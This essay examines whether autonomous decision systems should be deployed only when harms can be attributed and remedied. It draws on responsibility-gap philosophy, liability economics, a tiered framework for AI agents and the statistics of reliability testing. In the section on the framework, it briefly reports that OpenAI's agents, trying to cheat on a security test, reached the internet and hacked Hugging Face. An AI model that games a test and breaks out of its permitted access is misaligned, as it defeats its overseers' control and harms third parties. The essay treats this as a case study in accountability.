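# Attribution and remedy as conditions for deploying autonomous decision systems, and planning for their failure

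## What the deployment condition says

Under the deployment condition, an autonomous system should not make consequential decisions unless people can attribute the harm it does and remedy it. To attribute a harm is to show which system caused it and which person or organisation must answer for it. A remedy is what someone then does for the person harmed. The condition usually comes with the advice that whoever deploys such a system should plan for its failure. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the statistical reason: with enough products and services relying on AI, some will fail even if AI does the right thing nearly all the time, and questions of attribution and remedy will then arise. Supporters of the condition want those questions settled before the failure.

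Objectors reply that people should assume that a good system works well. Officials, drivers and doctors make mistakes too, and Villasenor himself allows that machines can decide more consistently and reliably than people do. If a machine makes half as many mistakes as the clerks it would replace, then every month an agency delays it to build an appeals office, clerks make errors that the machine would have avoided. On this view, the effort belongs in building and testing the system. Once it has passed its tests, operators and courts may adopt a presumption of correct working, treating its output as right until someone shows that it is wrong.

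Versions of the condition already exist in official documents. UNESCO asks its member states to ensure that people can always attribute responsibility for an AI system, including "in cases of remedy", to a person or an existing legal entity. A memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, comes closer to a prohibition. An agency that uses what OMB calls high-impact AI must test it beforehand, monitor it, and offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". The agency must stop any use that does not comply with these and the other minimum practices. The White House presented the memorandum and its companion as a removal of "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), so the stop rule is unlikely to stem from hostility towards the technology.

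OMB's rule is still weaker than the deployment condition. Its minimum practices don't require agencies to compensate anyone. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, so the rule accepts the objectors' argument as grounds for an exception.

### Decisions, systems and the people behind them

A consequential decision is one that changes someone's money, liberty, health, safety, work or legal standing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, covering decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the National Law Review (2026), excludes technology used for fraud prevention. OMB lists benefit fraud detection among the uses it presumes to be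 high-impact, which seems the better choice here because a fraud flag can harm a claimant as much as a refusal can.

The condition does not apply below this threshold. In slides published by the Colorado General Assembly (2025), the presenter accepts general-purpose AI tools where the stakes are low, as in summarising documents. The presenter also accepts them where someone can verify the output independently, or where a broader accountability framework exists, as in drug discovery.

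An autonomous system is a machine that produces outputs or takes actions without a person choosing or approving each one. People still buy it, set its limits and have the power to switch it off. OMB's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow human-written rules, but such a program counts as autonomous here if no one checks its decisions before they go out, since a person it wrongly turns down is harmed just as much as if the code were complex.

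*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a spectrum of autonomy, from advisory systems, where a human in charge carries out the recommended action, to systems to which people delegate both the decision and the action. People can disagree about where a system sits on this spectrum. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) recounts a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth by families of deceased patients, who allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

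A reviewer may sign whatever the machine produces, so a signature does not settle such a dispute. The Colorado act contains a usable test, under which human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to override the decision, is trained for the task, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Where approval falls well short of that, it is fair to treat the system as autonomous, even if the organisation chart assigns the decision to a person.

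Responsibility for an autonomous decision system can fall on its operator or its developer. The operator, which many statutes call the "deployer", is the person or organisation that puts the system to use and sets what it may decide. The developer is the person or organisation that built or trained it. One company may be both. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media, observes that AI agents are neither human nor legal persons and that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable.

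### An invented example: the benefits agency

The following case and its figures are invented. A government agency, the operator, uses a system to decide 2,000,000 benefit claims a year, each from a different person. No official looks at a claim before the decision goes out. A software company, the developer, built and maintains the system.

The system decides 99.5% of claims correctly. The other 0.5% comes to 10,000 people a year. Suppose for simplicity that every error is a refusal of money the claimant is legally owed, although a real system would also overpay some people. If the system refuses 400,000 claims a year, 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. Each refusal then has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, which is five times the overall error rate. An official who knows only the overall rate will underestimate the chance that a refused claimant was entitled to the money.

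One of the 10,000 is a woman who stopped work after a back injury. The system matches her to the payroll record of a stranger with the same name and a similar date of birth, counts the stranger's wages as hers and refuses her claim because the combined income is too high. The benefit is worth $800 a month. An official finds the mismatch five months later. By then she has gone without $4,000, taken out a loan and run up late charges on her rent.

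### Causing, blame, explaining and paying

People who call for "accountability" in a case like hers may want to know who or what caused the harm, to find who is to blame, to get an explanation, or to make someone pay. The terms for these aims overlap. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, "responsibility" can mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and "liability" generally means adverse legal consequences. "Accountability" covers explaining one's decisions and acting to do better after a bad result.

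The error in the woman's case had several causes. The matching step produced it, the company wrote that step, and the agency chose to run it without a human check. It is harder to say who is to blame, because the company may have tested its method thoroughly and the agency may have followed every guideline it had. Burton and colleagues point out that a person can help cause an outcome without having the robust control that would make blame fair. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and blame seems called for, but nobody fairly deserves it.

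She is still owed an explanation. *Accountability in AI*, published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, calls this duty answerability and says that competent people must be able to justify a system's results in plain language. The paper separates this from auditability, the keeping of records that let others check how people built and used the system. In practice, the two depend on each other. If the agency kept no record of which payroll entry the system used, an official can apologise to the woman but cannot tell her what to contest. Under the Colorado act, which gives a sense of the minimum, the operator has thirty days after an adverse decision to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it.

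Liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm, can exist without blame. Under strict liability in American product law, as Villasenor describes it, an injured consumer does not have to show that anyone was careless or where in design or manufacture the defect arose. Besides fairness to the victim, one reason for such rules is to give somebody an incentive to prevent harm. For that reason, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* calls for at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes.

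Attribution under the deployment condition therefore means identifying the system that caused the harm and a person or organisation that must explain the harm and see that it is remedied. It does not require finding someone to blame. In the woman's case, attribution is complete when she can learn that the agency's system refused her because of a particular payroll record, and that the agency must deal with her complaint. She does not need to know whether the agency will later recover the money from the company.

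Attribution also does not always require an account of the machine's inner workings. Killoran and Park note that full traceability is rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, yet responsibility there still attaches clearly to people's decisions about design, deployment and governance. Supporters and critics of the condition disagree about how far this comparison applies to AI.

### What counts as a remedy

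Remedies come in four kinds, and the woman would need all of them. Reversal means the agency withdraws the refusal and grants the claim. Restoration returns what she lost, here $4,000 in arrears, with interest. Compensation covers her other losses, such as the cost of the loan, the late charges on her rent, the distress and the hours she spent on the telephone. Correction of the system means changing the matching step so that it doesn't confuse other people who share a name.

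*Putting things right*, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's guidance for British public bodies, includes all of these remedies, along with an apology and an acknowledgement of responsibility. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments and the health service, says a public body should first try to put the person back in the position she would have been in without the error, and compensate her if it cannot. The Ombudsman also asks for remedies, where appropriate, for others who suffered from the same maladministration. This matters more with machines than with clerks, because a machine can have a systematic fault, one defect that produces the same error in many cases. If the matching step accounts for 3,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals, an agency that corrects only the woman's file leaves 2,999 people still wrongly refused.

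A remedy does not have to undo the harm. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) covers gross violations of human rights, which are far graver than a refused benefit. Many of the remedies it lists, such as medical and psychological care, public disclosure of the truth, commemoration, and guarantees against repetition, could not restore a victim's former life. It also counts a person as a victim whether or not anyone has identified the perpetrator, so the right to a remedy does not depend on establishing who is to blame.

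What counts as a remedy determines how strict the deployment condition is. Requiring a remedy to undo the harm would keep machines out of every decision that could kill someone, however many lives they saved. But if any payment were enough, a rich operator could buy permission to injure people. Most of the difficulty with irreversible harm is in finding a standard between these two.

The word "can" also needs a careful definition. The condition protects very little unless "can" means that an ordinary claimant would probably get the remedy without a lawyer or unusual persistence. The Colorado act gives people a chance of human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no private right to sue. A person in Colorado may therefore have a right to review that she cannot enforce herself.

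### Wrong, harmful and disliked

The 390,000 people whom the agency's system correctly refuses will mostly dislike the result too, and some will complain, but their dislike doesn't make the output wrong. An output is wrong when it departs from the facts or from the rules the decision is supposed to follow, and harmful when it leaves someone worse off, for example in money, liberty or health.

These can occur separately. The system might record the woman's postcode wrongly and still pay her the right sum on the right day. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy* also acknowledges that not all maladministration causes injustice or hardship. Conversely, a man whom the system correctly refuses may be unable to pay his rent. His complaint is with the legislature that set the income limit, and fixing the software would not help him.

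*Redress and Remedy*, by the advocacy group Masaar, argues that AI can decide wrongly even when it functions as designed. The matching step worked as its designers intended when it paired the woman with a stranger, so an agency that looked only for crashes and error messages would miss the mistake.

Colorado's legislators defined an "adverse outcome" to include any denial of a service, whether or not the denial was correct. That definition is sensible for deciding who gets a notice and may ask for a review, because nobody yet knows which denials are mistaken. It would be a poor measure of harm, because in the benefits example it would count all 400,000 denials when only 10,000 were mistaken. The opposite error is to assume that everyone who complains was correctly denied, which would miss the 10,000 mistaken denials among the 390,000 correct ones.

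The strictest supporters of the condition would not let any system make consequential decisions until attribution and remedy are in place. Advocates of planning for failure want every operator, however good its system, to prepare to detect errors, stop them and repair the damage. Those who would presume that a system works correctly argue that people should rely on a well-tested one, and that heavy safeguards can do more harm than the errors they catch. Others consider the condition largely redundant, because the law already holds some person or company responsible for what a machine does.

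## The case for refusing deployment without attribution and remedy

The worry behind the deployment condition began with ordinary software. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were ceasing to answer for the harm computers did, and described four barriers to holding anyone to account. The first, which she called the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have caused the harm. The second is that people treat bugs as a fact of nature, for which nobody has to answer. The third is that people blame the computer itself, which ends the inquiry. The fourth is that software companies claim the rights of ownership while their licences disclaim liability.

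The woman whose benefit claim the agency's system refused could meet all four. The company, the agency and perhaps a supplier of payroll data all contributed to the error. An official might tell her that every system has errors, or that "the computer" turned her down, and the contract between agency and company might exclude claims by people like her. These problems can arise without advanced technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that even with conventional technology, the search for the cause of a computer-related plane crash usually leads in many directions.

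Nissenbaum wanted to remove the barriers, for instance through clearer standards of care and strict liability for some defective software. People created most of these barriers and can remove them. An argument for refusing to deploy a machine therefore needs a reason to think that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what it does, even with perfect contracts and records.

### Machines that learn after delivery

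In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. An operator who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

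A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon, because the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

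Matthias traces the loss of control through several programming methods. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error in its working environment has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker must permit errors. A software agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

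Matthias concluded that society could either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap. He thought giving them up was unrealistic because traffic control and medical diagnosis were already too complex for simpler programs, and he asked for changes in moral practice and law instead. His argument provides a premise for refusing deployment, although he rejected that option himself.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, distinguish two kinds of lost control. Engineers lose some causal control over what a system can do, because it may acquire new behaviour, and they lose understanding of how it gets from input to output. This undermines a common method of certification, in which regulators approve one vehicle of a type on the assumption that the others will behave like it. Vehicles that learn on different roads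 may come to behave differently. Porter and colleagues also qualify Matthias's argument by noting that ignorance does not excuse someone who takes too little care to find out whether her actions will do harm.

This limit matters a great deal in Matthias's own medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and is meant for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Whoever installs it in a rural clinic knows that some healthy patients will be told they have cancer, but not which ones. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistical fact guarantees nothing about a single case, but an operator can arrange second opinions without knowing which results are wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, makes the related point that developers should not escape responsibility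 by saying that the exact path to a harm was too novel or obscure to foresee. Likewise, the benefits agency can expect to wrongly refuse about 10,000 claimants next year, even though it cannot name them.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The best-known argument that moves from the gap to a prohibition concerns war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks the reader to imagine an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that the soldiers were surrendering and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument can be set out in six steps:

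1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not justly responsible. Either they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and the buyer accepted the risk, or the weapon made a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not justly responsible, because the weapon chose the target and the officer's orders did not determine its choice.
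4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment would be appropriate, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow supports the opening step in two ways. The first is an argument from respect. He says that killing people when nobody will answer for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is practical, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that makes this the typical case.

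Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander does not control him, but he understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. He grants that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the fire remains responsible, and that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to abandon such approval as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies learn to jam communication links.

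Lauwaert (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility*, rejects both the demand for a responsible person and the claim that there is none. He argues that the demand conflicts with military theory and practice when taken as a description, and that it also fails as a moral rule. He also denies that responsibility requires control. In one of his examples, a scientist working with toxic substances stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and the spill makes many people ill. She did not control the fall, but she is still responsible because her job included keeping the windows closed.

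The example is persuasive, but the scientist still had control at an earlier moment and could have closed the window. In the military case, people control the earlier decisions to buy the weapon, test it, restrict where it flies and send it out, which weakens Sparrow's case against blaming the officer. This leaves unresolved the case in which everyone took proper care and the weapon still bombed the prisoners. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* proposes to solve the problem through the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility across ranks. That may work, but dividing responsibility among many officers could bring back the problem of many hands unless one of them must answer for the whole.

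Other writers question whether the machine itself must be ruled out as something that can be held responsible. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay published by The Gradient, disputes that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, avoid the question of suffering by borrowing from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, though nobody thinks the ship suffers. They propose that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or stop its software.

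The comparison holds only where there is something to seize. A ship is valuable and has to come into port, but someone can copy a program to another server in minutes. When Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison (cited in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*, 2026). Leibo and colleagues' scheme would therefore have to require agents to hold reserves before they act, and some person or company will usually have put up that money.

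These criticisms weaken Sparrow's argument least for a weapon that truly selects its own ends, and much more for ordinary decision systems. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that the gap is serious but that only autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, creates one. The software that confused two people with the same name has no such autonomy. Some philosophers deny that the gap exists at all.

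Sparrow is also looking for someone who deserves punishment, whereas the deployment condition requires attribution and remedy. Punishing an officer for a choice he did not control would be unfair, but making an agency explain a wrong refusal and pay the arrears is not unfair in the same way, because an agency can be liable without being to blame. The responsibility gap is therefore a poor reason for refusing deployment outside war. Supporters of the condition need reasons for attribution and remedy that hold when nobody is to blame.

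### Reasons that do not depend on blame

Attribution and remedy serve four purposes: justice to the injured, learning from error, legitimacy and incentives. People often call all four "accountability", but each requires something different from the operator.

The most familiar argument is justice to the injured. The woman has lost $4,000 in benefits and run up debts through no fault of her own, while the agency has saved money on clerks. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, discusses such losses within corrective justice, the theory that injury law exists to make wrongdoers repair the particular wrongs they did. On this theory it matters who pays, so a machine whose harm cannot be traced to anyone's wrong presents a difficulty. Someone who cares only that victims are made whole could accept a public fund that pays regardless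 of who caused the harm. Justice therefore always requires remedy, but it requires attribution only if the party that did the harm must pay.

Learning from an error requires tracing its cause, even where nobody owes compensation. If an official discovers that the woman's claim was wrongly refused and simply pays her, she has a remedy, but unless the agency also traces the error to the matching step, the system will go on confusing people who share a name. A system that learns from its results may not solve this, because it can learn only from errors that are recorded as errors. In the agency's data, a wrongly refused claimant who gives up looks the same as a correctly refused one. Porter and colleagues add that with a learning system it may be hard to tell a design error from something the system picked up in use. The two need different repairs, and an operator without good records could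 apply the wrong one.

The argument from legitimacy is that no one should be subject to power they cannot question. A contributor to the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes an applicant who cannot ask a computer for its reasons, cannot usefully challenge it, and may not know whom to petition instead. This complaint would hold even if the system were flawless, because the applicant would still have no answer and no way of knowing that the system was flawless.

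Legitimacy therefore covers outputs that people merely dislike. When the agency sends out its refusals, nobody yet knows which are wrong. Officials use the complaint procedure to tell wrong results from unwelcome ones, so they can't limit it in advance to people whose results were wrong. Suppose that 40,000 people complain and reviewers find that 4,000 of them were entitled to the money. The other 36,000 still learned why they were refused and had a person check the decision, and the agency could not have found the 4,000 without reviewing their complaints too.

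A right to question a decision does not guarantee a different outcome. The agency owes the 36,000 an explanation and a fair review, but not compensation. Legitimacy also does not require a human to make every decision, provided that a person with the authority to change a decision will consider challenges to it. On this ground, the benefits system could run without a clerk involved in each decision, as long as there was a working appeal.

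### What a chance of escape does to care

The incentive argument is the easiest to quantify. Champagne compares it to supply and demand, in that weaker consequences for causing harm will lead to more harm. The *Marginal Revolution* essay on untethered agents quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, as saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". The threat of a fine does not make a machine more careful, so the pressure has to fall on the people who build and run it.

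Consider an operator who cares only about money. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of spending, L the loss to the victim if harm occurs, and q the chance that the operator will be held to account and made to pay. It will choose x to make the following sum as small as possible:

x + q·p(x)·L

Suppose the loss would be 1,000 and the chance of harm without precautions is 10%. A precaution costing 40 would cut the chance to 5%. If the operator always has to pay for the harm it does (q = 1), it expects to pay 100 in damages without the precaution. With the precaution, it expects to pay 90 in total, 40 for the precaution and 50 in damages, so it buys the precaution.

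Now suppose only half of all harms are traced (q = 0.5). The operator expects to pay 50 without the precaution and 65 with it (40 for the precaution plus 25 for traced harms), so it skips the precaution. The public's expected loss is still 100 without the precaution and 50 with it. In this example, the operator takes proper care only if q is above 0.8.

A standard fix in the economics of law is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the share of harms that are traced. If only half are traced, a court charges the operator 2,000 for each loss of 1,000. The operator's expected bill is then 100 without the precaution and 90 with it, the same as if every harm were traced, so it takes the precaution again. This seriously challenges the deployment condition because it suggests that the public can get the same care without perfect attribution.

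However, of every 100 people harmed, 50 receive 2,000 each, twice what they lost, and the other 50 receive nothing. This is unjust, even though the incentives are right. A legislature could send the extra 1,000 from each payment to a fund for the untraced victims, which in this example would cover their losses. Those victims would still have to know that they had been harmed and prove it, which is often impossible for people whom a machine has quietly turned down.

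The multiplier also depends on q staying fixed, but the operator can influence q. Suppose the court has fixed damages at 2,000, and the operator stops keeping logs, so that victims can trace only a quarter of the harms. Without the precaution, the operator now expects to pay 0.25 × 10% × 2,000, which is 50. Keeping honest records and buying the precaution would cost 90. The operator saves 40 by making harms harder to trace, and the chance of harm remains 10%. When q is very small, the multiplied damages may exceed what the operator can pay, and at q = 0 no multiplier helps.

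This gives supporters a good reason to insist on attribution in advance. Record-keeping raises q, which an operator has little reason to do voluntarily. Champagne similarly concludes that any pressure on developers must come before release, because afterwards they can excuse themselves by pointing out that no causal link connects them to the harm.

The formula fits a company better than it fits a government agency. Officials who decide whether to buy the precaution do not pay damages themselves, and the agency may treat compensation as a charge on another budget. A company may also take care to protect its reputation even where q is low. The figures show a pressure towards too little care, but not how strongly it acts on a given operator.

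### Judges and states that cannot be sued

Requiring attribution and remedy can look hypocritical, since human institutions often fail the same test. In American law, people generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a judicial decision, even a badly mistaken one, or sue a state without its consent. Someone who spends a year in prison because of a judge's error may receive no compensation. If a society tolerates that, it seems odd to forbid a machine from deciding parking fines until a compensation scheme exists.

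Part of the answer is that a judge's immunity from damages removes only one remedy out of several. Her name is on the judgment, she normally has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse her, so attribution is complete and legitimacy is largely satisfied. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years the law has given legal standing to things that are not human, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom it could locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it.

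The usual justification for judicial immunity doesn't apply to machines either. Judges have immunity so that they can decide cases without fear of being sued by disappointed litigants. A machine has no such fear. Its operator might, but the incentive argument implies that operators should have some fear of claims.

Even so, the objection means that supporters cannot call a decision illegitimate whenever full compensation is unavailable, unless they are willing to say the same of court decisions. It is also unclear why a benefits agency that employs careless clerks and hears no appeals should be forbidden to replace them with a more accurate machine, still without offering appeals. The agency could ignore claimants no more easily than before, and it would wrongly refuse fewer of them. The more defensible condition is that a machine should leave people with no less attribution and no less remedy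 than the arrangement it replaces, and that both should improve where that arrangement was already poor. Supporters can add that introducing a machine is a good time to improve them, because a fault in it may affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

### Sorting systems by danger and ownership

Another way to make the condition less absolute is to vary it with the system. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed the canine agentic framework, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that the framework is modelled on medieval English law, which treated domestic dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves differently. Weinstock gives further examples in a Harvard Gazette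 interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline did not want to honour | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates those harmed |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps to rank patients in an emergency room | Closer regulation, with the owner liable |
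| Fox | Low | No | An open-source language model that thousands of developers have copied and altered | Mostly tolerated, with liability for malicious or extremely careless creators |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner | Kept away from anything dangerous |

Only the wolves face something like a prohibition. Weinstock suggests that agents carry digital "collars", standard data identifying the owner and the agent's permissions. A bank's website could turn away an agent without a collar, and a shop could let it browse but not buy. This moves enforcement from the operator, who may be unknown, to the places where an agent would do damage. For harm that still cannot be traced to anyone, he proposes industry-funded insurance pools, government compensation funds, or a legal status for agents like that of corporations.

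He takes the possibility of real wolves seriously. They could arise through delegation, when agents hand work to other agents through so many layers that nobody can connect the result to the person who gave the first instruction. They could also arise through neglect, when someone sets an agent running and forgets it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, gained access to the internet and hacked into the platform Hugging Face. *Harvard Magazine* presents this as one version of the wolf scenario. The example fits badly because OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, so they were out of control but not ownerless.

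That case points to a weakness in the framework. Weinstock describes an agent's "domesticity" as either its relationship to a responsible party or how far people can control it. But a company may own a system it cannot control and still be answerable for the damage, just as a pit bull's owner is answerable for a bite he did not command. Attribution depends on ownership, while control matters more for deciding how dangerous the system is.

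The benefits system would be a pit bull, because it can deprive people of the money they live on and the agency clearly owns it. The framework would let the agency deploy it under closer regulation, but that might not get the woman paid. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which *Harvard Magazine* classes with the Pomeranians, told business owners that they could take a share of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The city clearly owned the chatbot but never had to answer for the advice in court.

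## The case for planning for failure

With clear ownership of the benefits system, the agency could still find and pay thousands of wrongly refused claimants only if it had prepared. Preparing makes sense even if the agency thinks the system is good, because tests cannot rule out a serious fault, and such a fault can do a great deal of damage before somebody stops it.

### What a clean test can show

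If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To say with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. The benefits agency decides two million claims a year, so its system would have to decide every claim correctly for eighteen months.

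The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still comply with almost 0.6% of such requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does not dismiss such tests, which measure common failures well but are poor at excluding rare ones. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single harmful answer is for the higher one. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give the higher rate a chance of about 44% after a clean result.

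In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out what this means for an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. The requirement is not excessive, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of having one within thirty years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

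Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. The agency could rerun years of old benefits claims overnight, but this would test the system only if someone knew the right answer to each claim. If an official needs half an hour to check a claim, three million claims would occupy about 900 officials for a year. Revisiting their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the answer key are right. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

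A developer's good record also gives operators some grounds for confidence, but it cannot support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, n successes in n projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh project falls short.

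These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability. If the agency tested its system on claims from a year of steady employment, the results would be weak evidence of how the system would perform in a recession in which many claimants had irregular earnings from several jobs.

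Updates cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to remove one fault may introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one may be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure arising from the fix. An operator can reasonably argue that most of the program has not changed, but must then show that the change cannot affect the rest. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that each additional failure during testing means significantly more testing before an assessor can support a claim of reliability.

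A newer method deals with kinds of failure that nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can fix known kinds of failure or make contingency plans for them. Its algorithm calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next run will produce a new kind, and testers can stop once the bound is low enough. But the bound never reaches zero, so if the agency stopped at 0.1%, as many as 2,000 claims a year could still fail in ways its testers had never seen.

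### One fault, thousands of claims

If the agency's 2 million claims a year were divided equally among 1,000 clerks, a clerk who misread a rule could get at most 2,000 claims a year wrong, and a colleague might notice. An automated system that handled all the claims would apply the same error to every claim the rule covers.

Suppose an update to the benefits system introduces a systematic fault that wrongly refuses 5% of all claims. The system then makes about 270 extra wrong decisions a day. The fault will have affected about 8,300 people if the agency finds it after a month, and 200,000 if it finds it after two years. Real benefit and accounting systems have repeated errors for years.

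The objection that a machine with half the clerks' error rate should start work without delay depends on how quickly somebody catches the machine's faults. The system normally makes 10,000 errors a year, and the clerks would make 20,000. If the agency finds the fault within a month, the system makes about 18,300 errors that year, still slightly fewer than the clerks. If the fault lasts two years, the system makes 220,000 errors against the clerks' 40,000, and it would need eighteen fault-free years to make up the difference.

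Running a second program as a check gives limited protection because both programs can fail on the same input. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. If one matching program treats two strangers with the same name and similar dates of birth as the same person, a second program is likely to do so too.

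Faults can also cause damage faster than people can react. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes an example. Knight, a stockbroker, was installing new software on eight servers that sent orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched on the old function. On 1 August 2012, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending out more orders without counting those already filled. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

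### Coupling and lost skill

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation for such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. He called it tightly coupled if each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to pause or improvise. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they happen often.

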